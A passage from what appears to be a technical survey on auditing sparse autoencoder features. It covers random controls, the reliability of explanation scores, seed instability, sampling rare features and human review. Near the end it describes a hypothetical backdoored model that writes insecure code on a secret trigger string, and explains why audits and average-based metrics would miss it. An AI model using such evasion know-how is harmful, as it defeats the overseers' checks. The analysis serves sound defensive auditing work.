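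An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would preserve all the other facts while failing to alter the intended one. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen control explained none of the variance in the activations and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. Similar scores in that range are therefore almost no evidence about either dictionary. The scores of about 0.72 in the table are well above it.

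The claim that the controls "match" trained dictionaries is therefore too strong. Across three layers in two models, the trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The interpretability scores come from a single training run, so it is unclear whether the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 would recur. Still, a probing score of 0.72 doesn't prove that a dictionary has learned features, because random directions reach 0.69.

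### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in 100 dimensions and formed each data point as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. The researchers then trained four types of sparse autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and compared each true direction with the closest one in the dictionary.

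When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

A more realistic version had features that activated on anywhere from about three in a million data points to six in a hundred. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance and still miss more than 90% of the features.

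These percentages may not apply to language models. The artificial data had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the Gemma dictionaries had about 160 in 2,304, so the artificial features interfered with one another more. The artificial features were also independent, unlike concepts in real text. But in a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, and the other types again had high explained variance but recovered the features poorly. TopK did not keep this advantage on Gemma, where its frozen controls also came close to the fully trained dictionary.

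### What the random controls imply

Sparse autoencoders may learn very little. The artificial data supports this interpretation, and so does the training of one Gemma dictionary. After 5% of the training steps, the dictionary already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have confirmed, that the encoder mainly learns to choose useful combinations from a large set of nearly random directions.

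The controls may also preserve real structure from the text. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of concepts with few active at a time, $D$ contains their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions are now different, but the same few concepts are active. A sparse autoencoder could still find these concepts, even though $W$ is untrained. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks create sparsity. Even Gaussian noise became easier to describe with a few features after it passed through a small random network. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

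The scores may also mostly measure simple patterns in the input. Labels for single words are easy to write and grade, whether or not the model uses those words.

Preserved structure and simple patterns together explain the evidence from untrained transformers better than the idea that dictionaries learn little. They explain both the collapse when the input is noise and the low entropy of the random models' features. The argument that dictionaries learn little relies mainly on artificial data and on controls that can still learn a good deal.

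The label "tasks" is accurate for a feature that is active on "tasks", even in an untrained model. In an audit, the random control is therefore an objection only if the developer also claims that the feature shows something the model learned or uses in its computations.

To test that stronger claim, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen controls with the same data and settings as the real dictionary. The auditor should then compare the gap on each task instead of giving a single pass or fail. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor, so this is practical for small dictionaries if the developer has published the training settings.

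### Features that pass the controls

A test that rejects random controls can still accept wrong interpretations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) argues this with examples from physics and interpretability. The physics example shows why controls are necessary. Scientists may accept a simplified model of a system if the model can predict its own future states. A model that reduces every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems despite containing no information about any of them.

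The interpretability example shows why controls are not enough. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries on two layers of each of two small Pythia models. They labeled each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. The test rejected all 16 false candidates they tried, which included random directions, scrambled features and nearly dead features.

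The researchers then took the 150 features with the strongest associations in each dictionary and removed them from the model's activations one at a time. If the label describes what a feature does, its removal should harm predictions of the labeled token $C$ more than other predictions. They measured this with

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction error where $C$ is the next token, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if $S_f$ was above 1.96 and the predictions of $C$ became worse.

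Of the 405 features with enough data and suitable comparisons, 45% passed. When the researchers removed features with similar activity but different labels, only 0.5% passed. The labels gave information about what the features do, but most of the accepted features failed.

Some features may fail because the test misses real effects. To measure how often it does, the researchers removed directions they had calculated would affect a given token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the labeled features passed. If the test detects real features equally well, about 44% of the labeled features have the expected effect. In the larger model, removing the calculated directions often had the wrong effect, so failures there are hard to interpret.

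The result also depends on the type of intervention. When the researchers added features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed that test, and 70% passed at least one of the two. The labels were single tokens chosen by counting, and written explanations could do better or worse.

### Scoring the same features again

Even a score that beats every random control is of little use for judging a feature if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. For *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and three colleagues scored features from dictionaries for Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B repeatedly, changing one part of the pipeline at a time:

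- the text collection: the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- the random draw of activating examples
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the label, using paraphrases

Gemini Flash scored all the labels, both its own and GPT-4o mini's. The team used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is high if a feature's strongest activations are on passages that fit the label.

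They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores for the same feature. If these are 0.01 and 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, so three-quarters of the variance comes from repeated scoring of the same feature. By convention, ICC values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

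The table gives the results for Pythia and then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

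The true ICC in this formula can't be negative, but an estimate from a sample can. A negative estimate means that repeated scores for one feature differed at least as much as scores for different features.

Detection was the most stable score overall. It had the highest ICC in both models when the text collection or the explainer changed, and was close to the highest when the wording changed, but it was still unreliable when the draw changed. Detection is likely more stable because it only tests whether a whole passage fits the label, while simulation also requires the right tokens and strengths. Two explainers that identify the same subject will therefore probably get similar detection scores even if they describe it differently.

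Fuzzing had a low ICC even when only the wording changed. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording and advise against relying on it alone. This conflicts with the earlier finding by Paulo and colleagues that fuzzing agreed best with simulation and human ratings. The low ICC isn't enough to resolve the conflict, because the ICC is also low when features have very similar scores, even if each score varies only a little.

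Changing the text collection can alter a score for a legitimate reason. For example, a feature for programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia and GitHub. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which van der Ben and colleagues regard as similar. The Pile is deliberately varied, though, so some of that difference may also be legitimate.

### Why pipeline choices outweigh architecture

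Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three dictionary designs and estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in scores. The four pipeline choices together contributed more than the dictionary design for every score on both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The design's share was largest for detection scores on Apertus, at 11%, compared with 50% for the text collection.

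The designs differed little. The largest gap between two of them was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation on Pythia, and those two were almost equal on fuzzing. Each feature's score also depends on a small set of passages, so drawing different passages can change it considerably.

This is a bigger problem for individual features than for averages. In the invented example with an ICC of 0.25, the average score of 250 features would have a standard error of only about 0.01 from repeated scoring, because independent errors mostly cancel. A comparison of two dictionaries could therefore give the same result with a different draw even if the individual scores changed.

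The effect of changing the text collection doesn't cancel out in the same way. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across the four collections. Its average detection score varied much less, from 0.655 to 0.688.

Stable averages can also give a false impression of which features have the best labels. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features in one run with the ten highest in another. Their measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

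$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They then divided this overlap by the overlap expected between random lists. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the real lists from different draws overlapped about as much as random ones, or less.

Choosing the ten highest-scoring features makes the problem worse. When many features have similar true scores, the ones at the top are mostly those that happened to be tested on easy passages, and their scores will probably fall when new passages are drawn. Someone who selects features for an alarm by their label scores could get a completely different set after another draw.

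Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations from different runs remained very similar even when the scores changed substantially, so comparing the explanations won't reveal the change in scores.

### A stability check and its limits

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check that an auditor can run before interpreting any scores. The auditor repeats the scoring several times with one factor changed, preferably the draw, because changing it takes the fewest resources. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top lists overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

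The overlap threshold is very lenient. With 250 features and lists of ten, twice the chance level is less than one shared feature on average. An auditor who wants to select individual features needs a much stricter threshold.

Averaging several runs can make scores more reliable. If the errors are independent, the average of $m$ runs has an ICC of

$$\mathrm{ICC}_m = \frac{m\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

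Detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.178 across draws. By this formula, an auditor would have to average five draws to raise the ICC to 0.5 and 14 to raise it to 0.75. On Apertus, the auditor would need 14 and 40 draws. The ICC estimates for simulation and purity were below zero, so there is no evidence that averaging would help for those scores.

The check measures reliability but not accuracy, because a scorer that consistently associates deception with crime fiction would give a misleading label the same high score every time. The evidence for the check is limited to one scorer, one layer per model and 100 to 267 features per test. Van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to other scorers or layers.

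They also ask researchers to report the text collection, how they selected examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Their list should also include the scorer, because a weaker scorer can lower every score.

### Training the dictionary again

Repeated scoring uses the same dictionary each time, but the dictionary itself depends on the random weights that training starts from, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and found that dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

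Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect in three language models, two datasets and several dictionary designs. TopK dictionaries depended more on the random seed than ReLU dictionaries did, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

More recently, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in a separately trained dictionary. Stable features, those likely to reappear, contributed most to reconstructing activations and predicting text. Unstable features had little individual effect, and most responded to rare surface patterns such as particular word forms.

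However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features reflect structure that recurs across seeds but that each dictionary divides differently. Suppose a model represents some property as a point on a plane. One dictionary might have four features pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another might have four at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Each can rebuild any point on the plane with at most two active features, but every feature in one dictionary is at least 45 degrees from every feature in the other. An explainer could label both sets accurately, and the two sets of labels might still have little in common.

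An auditor therefore has no single feature set to check. Audit results apply to one dictionary, and even perfect labels don't show that another training run would produce the same features. If a developer's safety case depends on a particular feature, such as one for deception, the auditor should ask whether it recurs under other seeds. A missing feature is also only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another seed might have produced a feature for it.

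## Finding and checking rare features

Every score described so far needs passages where the feature is active. A feature with no such passages usually drops out of the audit, so the average score covers only the remaining features.

An auditor may fail to find a feature for a subject such as Zennor, a small village in Cornwall, for several reasons. The dictionary may have a Zennor feature that is active on so few tokens that none are in the auditor's sample. The dictionary may have no such feature, even though the model can answer questions about the village. Or the feature may be active every day in a travel company's chatbot but never in the news articles that the auditor used. More text of the same kind helps only if the feature is rarely active. If the feature is missing, the auditor needs another dictionary or another method. If the feature is active in the chatbot but not in news articles,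 the auditor needs text that resembles the chatbot's real use.

### How much text a rare feature needs

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10 million. In a sample of $N$ tokens, the expected number of activations is $\lambda = N / 10^7$. If activations are independent, the probability of exactly $k$ of them is very nearly

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Templeton et al. and Paulo et al. both used samples of 10 million tokens. In a sample that size, the expected number of activations, $\lambda$, is 1, so about 37% ($e^{-1}$) of features this rare would never activate and would appear dead.

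A single activation is not enough to write a label, let alone test it. For a 95% chance of at least ten activations, $\lambda$ has to be about 15.7, which means 157 million tokens. One run records the activations of every feature, so a larger dictionary doesn't require more tokens, but rarer features do. A feature active on one token in a billion would need 15.7 billion tokens.

The formula also shows how often a feature could activate even if an auditor has never seen it do so. If a feature is never active in $N$ tokens, the 95% upper limit on its activation frequency is about $3/N$. A feature that never activates in 10 million tokens could therefore still have a frequency as high as one in 3.3 million.

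These figures are optimistic because activations cluster within documents. An article about Zennor will mention it repeatedly, and most other articles won't mention it at all. Suppose the feature activates ten times in each document where it appears. At the same overall frequency, such a document occurs once in 100 million tokens, and the probability of finding none in 10 million tokens rises from 37% to 90%. An auditor would need 300 million tokens for a 95% chance of finding even one. All ten activations might come from that one article, and the label could describe the article instead of the feature. Finding examples from ten different documents would take about 1.57 billion tokens, so an auditor should count documents as well as activations.

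### How rare features drop out

Paulo and colleagues found that, in the dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of each layer's features were active at most 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text, including the 15% that were never active. Their main tests use 40 activating passages to write a label and another 100 to score it, so a feature with fewer than 140 activating passages can't supply both sets.

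With text closer to the dictionary's training data, the share of features with fewer than 200 activations fell from 30% to 15%, and very few features were silent. Longer passages also reduced the number of silent features, perhaps because some features respond only to things that occur late in a long document. The share of features below 200 activations also depended on dictionary size, and was only about 10% in the 16,000-feature dictionary for the same model.

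Requiring a minimum number of examples can remove many more features. For Apertus 8B, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* sampled 2,000 features at random, and 264 of them were active in at least one of four text collections. Requiring ten activating examples removed 51% of those 264, leaving 130, or 6.5% of the original sample. The main cause is probably the small amount of text. Each collection had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, so a feature had to be active about once in every 32,000 tokens to produce ten activations. The study also ignored features whose activation never exceeded 100, so some of the missing features may have been weakly active.

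The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues also excluded most features in the widest dictionaries. Results like these describe the more common features in a dictionary, so a developer who quotes them should also report how many features were not tested.

Definitions of "dead" can hide the same loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests counting features as dead if they are active on less than 0.01% of inputs, but adds that the threshold should vary with the setting. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the same threshold as typical. On a sample of 10 million tokens, a feature with 999 activations would count as dead. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, the live features were active on average at most once in 40,000 tokens, or 0.0025%, so a live feature with average activity would count as dead under this rule.

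### Concepts without a feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether their dictionaries covered whole families of concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features with the highest activations on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label gave the concept, or part of it, as the feature's main subject.

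Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many areas, but in the dictionary of 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true figure could be higher, because a borough's feature may have ranked outside the top five or received a poor label, or lower, because nobody tested the labels on new text.

They then compared coverage with how often a concept's name occurs in text similar to the dictionary's training data, using 100 to 200 names from each of four families: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, which has about 12 million live features, that frequency is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. The rarest concepts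 with their own features are therefore about as rare as the feature in the worked example, and many of those features would not activate in a test of 10 million tokens.

By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If each feature must occur a fixed number of times before the autoencoder can learn it, the amount of training text would have to grow in proportion.

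This pattern comes from three dictionaries for one model. The dictionaries' training text was very similar to Claude's, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data or in the model's matters more. A dictionary can also represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

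Later tests suggest that the training method also affects coverage. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied ESM3, a protein model, using 187 biological concepts from a protein database. A concept counted as captured if at least one feature identified it with an F1 score above 0.7. An ordinary dictionary with 8,192 features captured 73 concepts. A dictionary a quarter of that size, trained on activations with their average subtracted, captured 100. Subtracting the average also reduced the number of dead features, so the result may still fit Anthropic's rule, which depends on the number of live features rather than total size.

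*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used artificial data with 16,384 known features, divided into five groups by frequency. Changes to training meant to keep features from becoming inactive improved recovery even in the rarest group. But the methods differed in sparsity, and the comparison by frequency used a single training run.

Searches for very rare concepts can still fail. In a test on bird photographs, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a feature for purple underparts and retrieved four images, none of which showed them. The paper attributes this failure to the small number of such birds in the training images. It also found that small groups of features matched the human annotations better than single features, so an auditor who looks for one feature per concept will underestimate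 coverage. None of these three tests used a general-purpose language model, so it is still unclear how many London boroughs a newer dictionary would cover.

### More text and better-chosen text

The simplest way to find activations of a seldom active feature is to run more text, but this fails if the text is of the wrong kind. Of 300 Pythia features in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 258 were active on the Pile, 215 on Wikipedia and 190 on all four text collections. Suppose a feature is active on one in 1,000 tokens of a company's chat logs because it responds to the format of booking requests there. About 3,000 tokens of those logs would give a 95% chance of an activation, again assuming independence. Running more web text would not help if the format never occurs on the public web.

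An auditor can list the features that a dataset doesn't activate. *Less is Enough* (2026), a paper about producing varied training data, fixes an activation threshold and counts a relevant feature as missing if no passage in the dataset reaches it. The researchers then write text for the missing features. They also show that a common substitute, grouping passages by overall similarity and checking that every group has some, can count a feature as covered when no passage activates it. A varied dataset can therefore miss the same features as a narrow one. An auditor can't tell from the list why a feature didn't activate, so dead features appear on it along with rare ones.

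Targeted searches, like the one proposed for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", take less compute than larger samples because the model only has to process the matching passages. They test a label's precision but give almost no information about its recall. If a feature labeled "Zennor" is also active on other Cornish villages, a search for "Zennor" will miss those activations, so the label will seem more accurate than it is.

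### Generated text and searches by concept

An auditor can also have a language model write the passages. The sensitivity test does this, but it needs 15 activating examples, which a silent feature doesn't have. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) instead describes a feature by its effect on the model's output. One of its methods compares the feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary to find the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. Another strengthens the feature on random prompts and records which token predictions change most.

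The researchers tested 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the descriptions, and the researchers assembled another 1,450 sequences from the tokens themselves. Of the features from the model's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, 62% activated on at least one of these prompts, compared with only 9.1% of those from its MLP layers. The paper gives the residual count as 491, which would be 53% if the sample was evenly split between the two types, as described, but by either figure more than half of the residual-stream features were not dead.

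The activations may still not occur in ordinary use. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt with only the beginning-of-text marker and one sampled token was enough. The sentences that Gemini wrote succeeded in only 12%. A single token after the marker is unusual input, and a feature had about 1,600 chances to become active. An auditor would have to try the same number of randomly chosen tokens to find out how much the descriptions helped.

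If a generated passage activates a feature, that proves the feature can be active, but generated passages can't show how often it is active or what else activates it. If no passage activates the feature, it may be dead, or its description may be wrong.

Searching by concept, as in the borough test, doesn't require a large text collection because the auditor writes the prompt. It suits an audit with a definite list of concerns, such as particular poisons or security flaws. But it can't find a feature for something not on the list, and looking at only five features on one token can miss a feature that is active on an earlier token or more weakly.

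### Dictionaries trained for one subject

If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, an auditor can train another dictionary that is more likely to have one. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a general dictionary and a small set of seed texts on the chosen subject. They search a large collection for similar texts and continue training the dictionary on those. Features that were too rare to learn from general text then occur often enough for the dictionary to learn them.

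For physics, the researchers used 9,200 tokens of seed text to find 13.9 million tokens of training text in a web collection. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, particularly on physics text in a different style from the seed text. Training repeatedly on the seed text improved results on similar text but worsened them on the other style, which suggests that the dictionary was learning the seed text's format.

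The physics dictionary covered more rare tokens than a dictionary trained further on general text. A token counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some feature promoted most. Coverage is indirect evidence, because a feature can promote a particle's name without responding to discussion of the particle.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a rare concept contributes very little. They used a tilted loss,

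$$\tilde L(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ controls how much the worst examples count. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and a rare one has a loss of 5. The average is 1.4. The tilted loss is 2.85 at $t = 1$ and 4.77 at $t = 10$, so reducing the loss on the rare example becomes the main way to improve. Training with a strong tilt covered more rare tokens and produced features with more predictive labels, but the features were broader and gave less precise control over the model. Specialized training without the tilt did not improve the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote and graded them, on ten passages per feature.

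The practical test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. After the researchers switched off the features responsible for this, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 76.0% with the general dictionaries and 88.5% with the specialized ones. At the same activation threshold, 908 specialized features and 602 general ones were active.

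Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after the change, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%. Gender is also not a rare concept, so this is better evidence for specialization than for finding rare features. In a harder version, which is closer to the problem of missing features, they kept only 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each general dictionary. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and specialized training raised it to 78.8%.

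Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the seed texts, so this remedy also requires the auditor to know what to look for. If the new dictionary it produces contains a Zennor feature, that is evidence that the model represents Zennor and that the developer's dictionary has a gap. It does not validate any label in the developer's dictionary, because further training can change the features.

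### Reading a feature from its weights

All the methods so far need text at some stage. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret features from the weights alone, which takes no more work for a rare feature than for a common one. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, they compute two scores for feature $i$:

$$\text{in}_i(t) = w_i \cdot e_t \qquad\qquad \text{out}_i(t) = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i) \cdot u_t$$

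Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder weight vector and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The model uses the vector $e_t$ to represent the token as input and $u_t$ to predict it as output. Norm is the scaling the model applies before predicting. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the token more likely. For one Gemma 2 9B feature, the tokens with the highest output scores include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", so an auditor could label its effect without any activating passages. SAEVerbalizer also works without activating passages, but relies on a trained model to interpret the direction.

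Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring output tokens are similar in spelling and in their vectors, and if its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met this standard. These percentages depend on the cutoffs, which they set at the median of one layer. The changes between layers depend less on that choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, output scores identified almost no features in the early layers and over half in the last one, while input scores worked best in the early layers.

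To check that the output scores describe a real effect, Liu and Deng switched off 100 semantic features per layer on the prompts that most activated them. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the model's score for the feature's top token changed more for the semantic feature than for a matched non-semantic one. This check needs a prompt that activates the feature, so it supports the method only for features that researchers have seen active. The auditor has to assume that the method works equally well for silent features.

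About three-quarters of the Gemma features did not pass. A feature may respond to a combination of ordinary words, a position in a list or the tone of a paragraph. No set of single tokens describes any of these. The weights also don't show how often the necessary combination occurs in real text.

A feature's weights may help an auditor tell whether it is rare or dead. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) initialized each feature's encoder and decoder weights to point in the same direction. After training, the features whose weights were still closely aligned were almost exactly the dead ones, because training had barely changed their weights. An auditor can use this check only if the developer initialized the weights in the same way. It may also work poorly on Gemma 2, where Liu and Deng found that encoder and decoder weights are highly aligned in general.

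### Rare features with serious effects

How often a feature activates is a poor guide to its importance. A feature that activates on one token in 10 million would activate 10,000 times a day in a service that processes 100 billion tokens a day. It may also activate more often in use than in ordinary text, because people can choose to type text that activates it.

The hardest case is a feature tied to a deliberate trigger. Suppose someone trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a particular random string, and one feature is active only on that string. The string never occurs in public text, so a larger sample won't include it. To search by concept, the auditor would have to guess the string, and a specialized dictionary would require seed texts that contain it. The weights might give a clue if the trigger were a single token, but a random string usually spans several.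 The feature's effect might be equally hard to interpret, because insecure code uses much the same tokens as secure code.

Measures based on averages will also make the feature look unimportant. Removing it would change nothing in ordinary text, so it would add nothing to explained variance or to the model's average accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features unlikely to recur in a second training run contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, which could also be true of a trigger feature.

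The dictionary may well have no feature for the trigger string. If the string never appeared in the dictionary's training text, nothing in training would have favored learning one. The trigger's effect on the activations would then appear partly in the reconstruction error and partly in features with other labels, so an audit could miss the trigger even if it confirmed every label in the dictionary.

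An operator could instead watch for rare features while the model is in use. Muhamed and colleagues propose marking features associated with rare concepts in advance and investigating whenever one is strongly active. Extending this to every feature that was silent in the audit would work only for small dictionaries. If 1% of a dictionary of 131,000 features were silent and each was active on one token in 10 million, the operator would get an alert about every 7,600 tokens. A million such features would produce an alert about every ten tokens.

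## Human review

People can write or score explanations for any feature with enough activating passages. They may notice errors that the explainer and scorer models share, such as labeling a crime fiction feature "deception". But people are slow and make mistakes too, and what can be concluded from their answers depends on the task.

### Writing, rating and predicting

Labels that people write from activating examples provide a baseline for the explainer. If machine labels score as well as those written by careful people, the explainer probably isn't limiting the scores. Human labels can also be wrong, so someone still has to test them.

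In a rating task, a person reads a feature's label next to passages that activate the feature and judges how well the label fits them. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), this is perhaps the most common way to evaluate explanations of neurons, and raters usually see only the strongest activations. Their ratings estimate the label's recall on those activations but not its precision.

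In a prediction task, a person reads the label and some new passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. The measured activations show which predictions were right. This is detection with a human scorer, and it tests both precision and recall if some of the passages don't activate the feature. SAEExplainer's test with three people was a small version of this task.

People can also predict a feature's activations without seeing its label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of image models in which people looked at the inputs that most and least activated a neuron, then guessed whether a new input would activate it strongly. An auditor who runs the test both with labels and with examples can distinguish a bad label from a feature with no clear pattern. If people predict well from the examples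 but badly from the label, the problem is the label.

### Anthropic's rubrics

An early human review combined writing and rating. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on a language model with a single layer. They set aside 460 features that were dead or extremely rare. One member of the team, Adam Jermyn, then scored a sample of features and neurons blind. For each one he formed an interpretation and gave points for:

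- his confidence in it (up to 3)
- how well the most active tokens fit it (up to 5)
- how well the tokens that the feature promotes fit it (up to 3)
- how specific it was (up to 3)

A feature could earn one more point if some of its promoted tokens did not fit but clearly differed in strength from those that did. The maximum score was 14 because a feature with full marks for promoted tokens could not earn this point.

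The team divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals to avoid judging only the strongest activations. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

That gap is too large for a few generous scores to explain. But Jermyn was the only rater, had helped write the rubric, and judged interpretations he had formed from the same examples. His scores are evidence that many features have a pattern a researcher can describe, but they don't test machine-written labels. Sampling from equal activation intervals also gives strong activations more weight than they have in ordinary text, and his interpretations fit strong activations better than weak ones.

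In 2024, Templeton and colleagues also wrote a rubric but had Claude 3 Opus do the rating, because they had found that newer models could rate text more accurately. People checked "a number of examples" to make sure Claude generally handled them correctly. Without a count or an error rate, an auditor can't tell from this check how often Claude's ratings were wrong.

### Agreement between people and automated scores

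Paulo and colleagues had people rate explanations against individual passages on a four-point scale: unrelated to the text, vaguely related, present but incomplete, or a description of the activation of the tokens. The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 passages, and each explanation's human score was its average rating over at least five passages. The rank correlation with these scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

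Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. With 81 explanations, the 95% range is roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.44 to 0.72 for simulation. The scale may also favor fuzzing, because its top option concerns tokens, which fuzzing tests and detection does not. Fuzzing's lead over surprisal and embedding is much more convincing, because their ranges do not overlap with fuzzing's.

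The top option also assumes that the passage has active tokens, so the raters probably saw few or no inactive passages. A label that was far too broad could therefore have received a high rating, which makes agreement with these ratings weak evidence that an automated score measures precision.

Noise in either score lowers the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{human}}\,R_{\text{auto}}}$$

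Each $R$ is the reliability of a score, which the intraclass correlation estimates. If the reliabilities were 0.7 for human scores and 0.8 for fuzzing scores, a true correlation of 0.92 would appear as 0.69. Paulo and colleagues give no measure of agreement between raters, so their correlation could be below 1 because people and fuzzing really disagree or just because the ratings are inconsistent.

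The formula also applies to the conflicting findings on fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing had a reliability of at most 0.35 when the sampled examples changed. That would limit its observed correlation with human ratings to 0.59, even if the human ratings were perfectly reliable. The fuzzing scores that correlated with human ratings at 0.69 must have been more reliable, perhaps because Paulo and colleagues usually tested each label on 200 passages.

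### Human and machine authors

In 2023, Bills and colleagues reported that "even GPT-4 gives worse explanations than humans". Their human explanations of GPT-2 neurons came partly from contractors.

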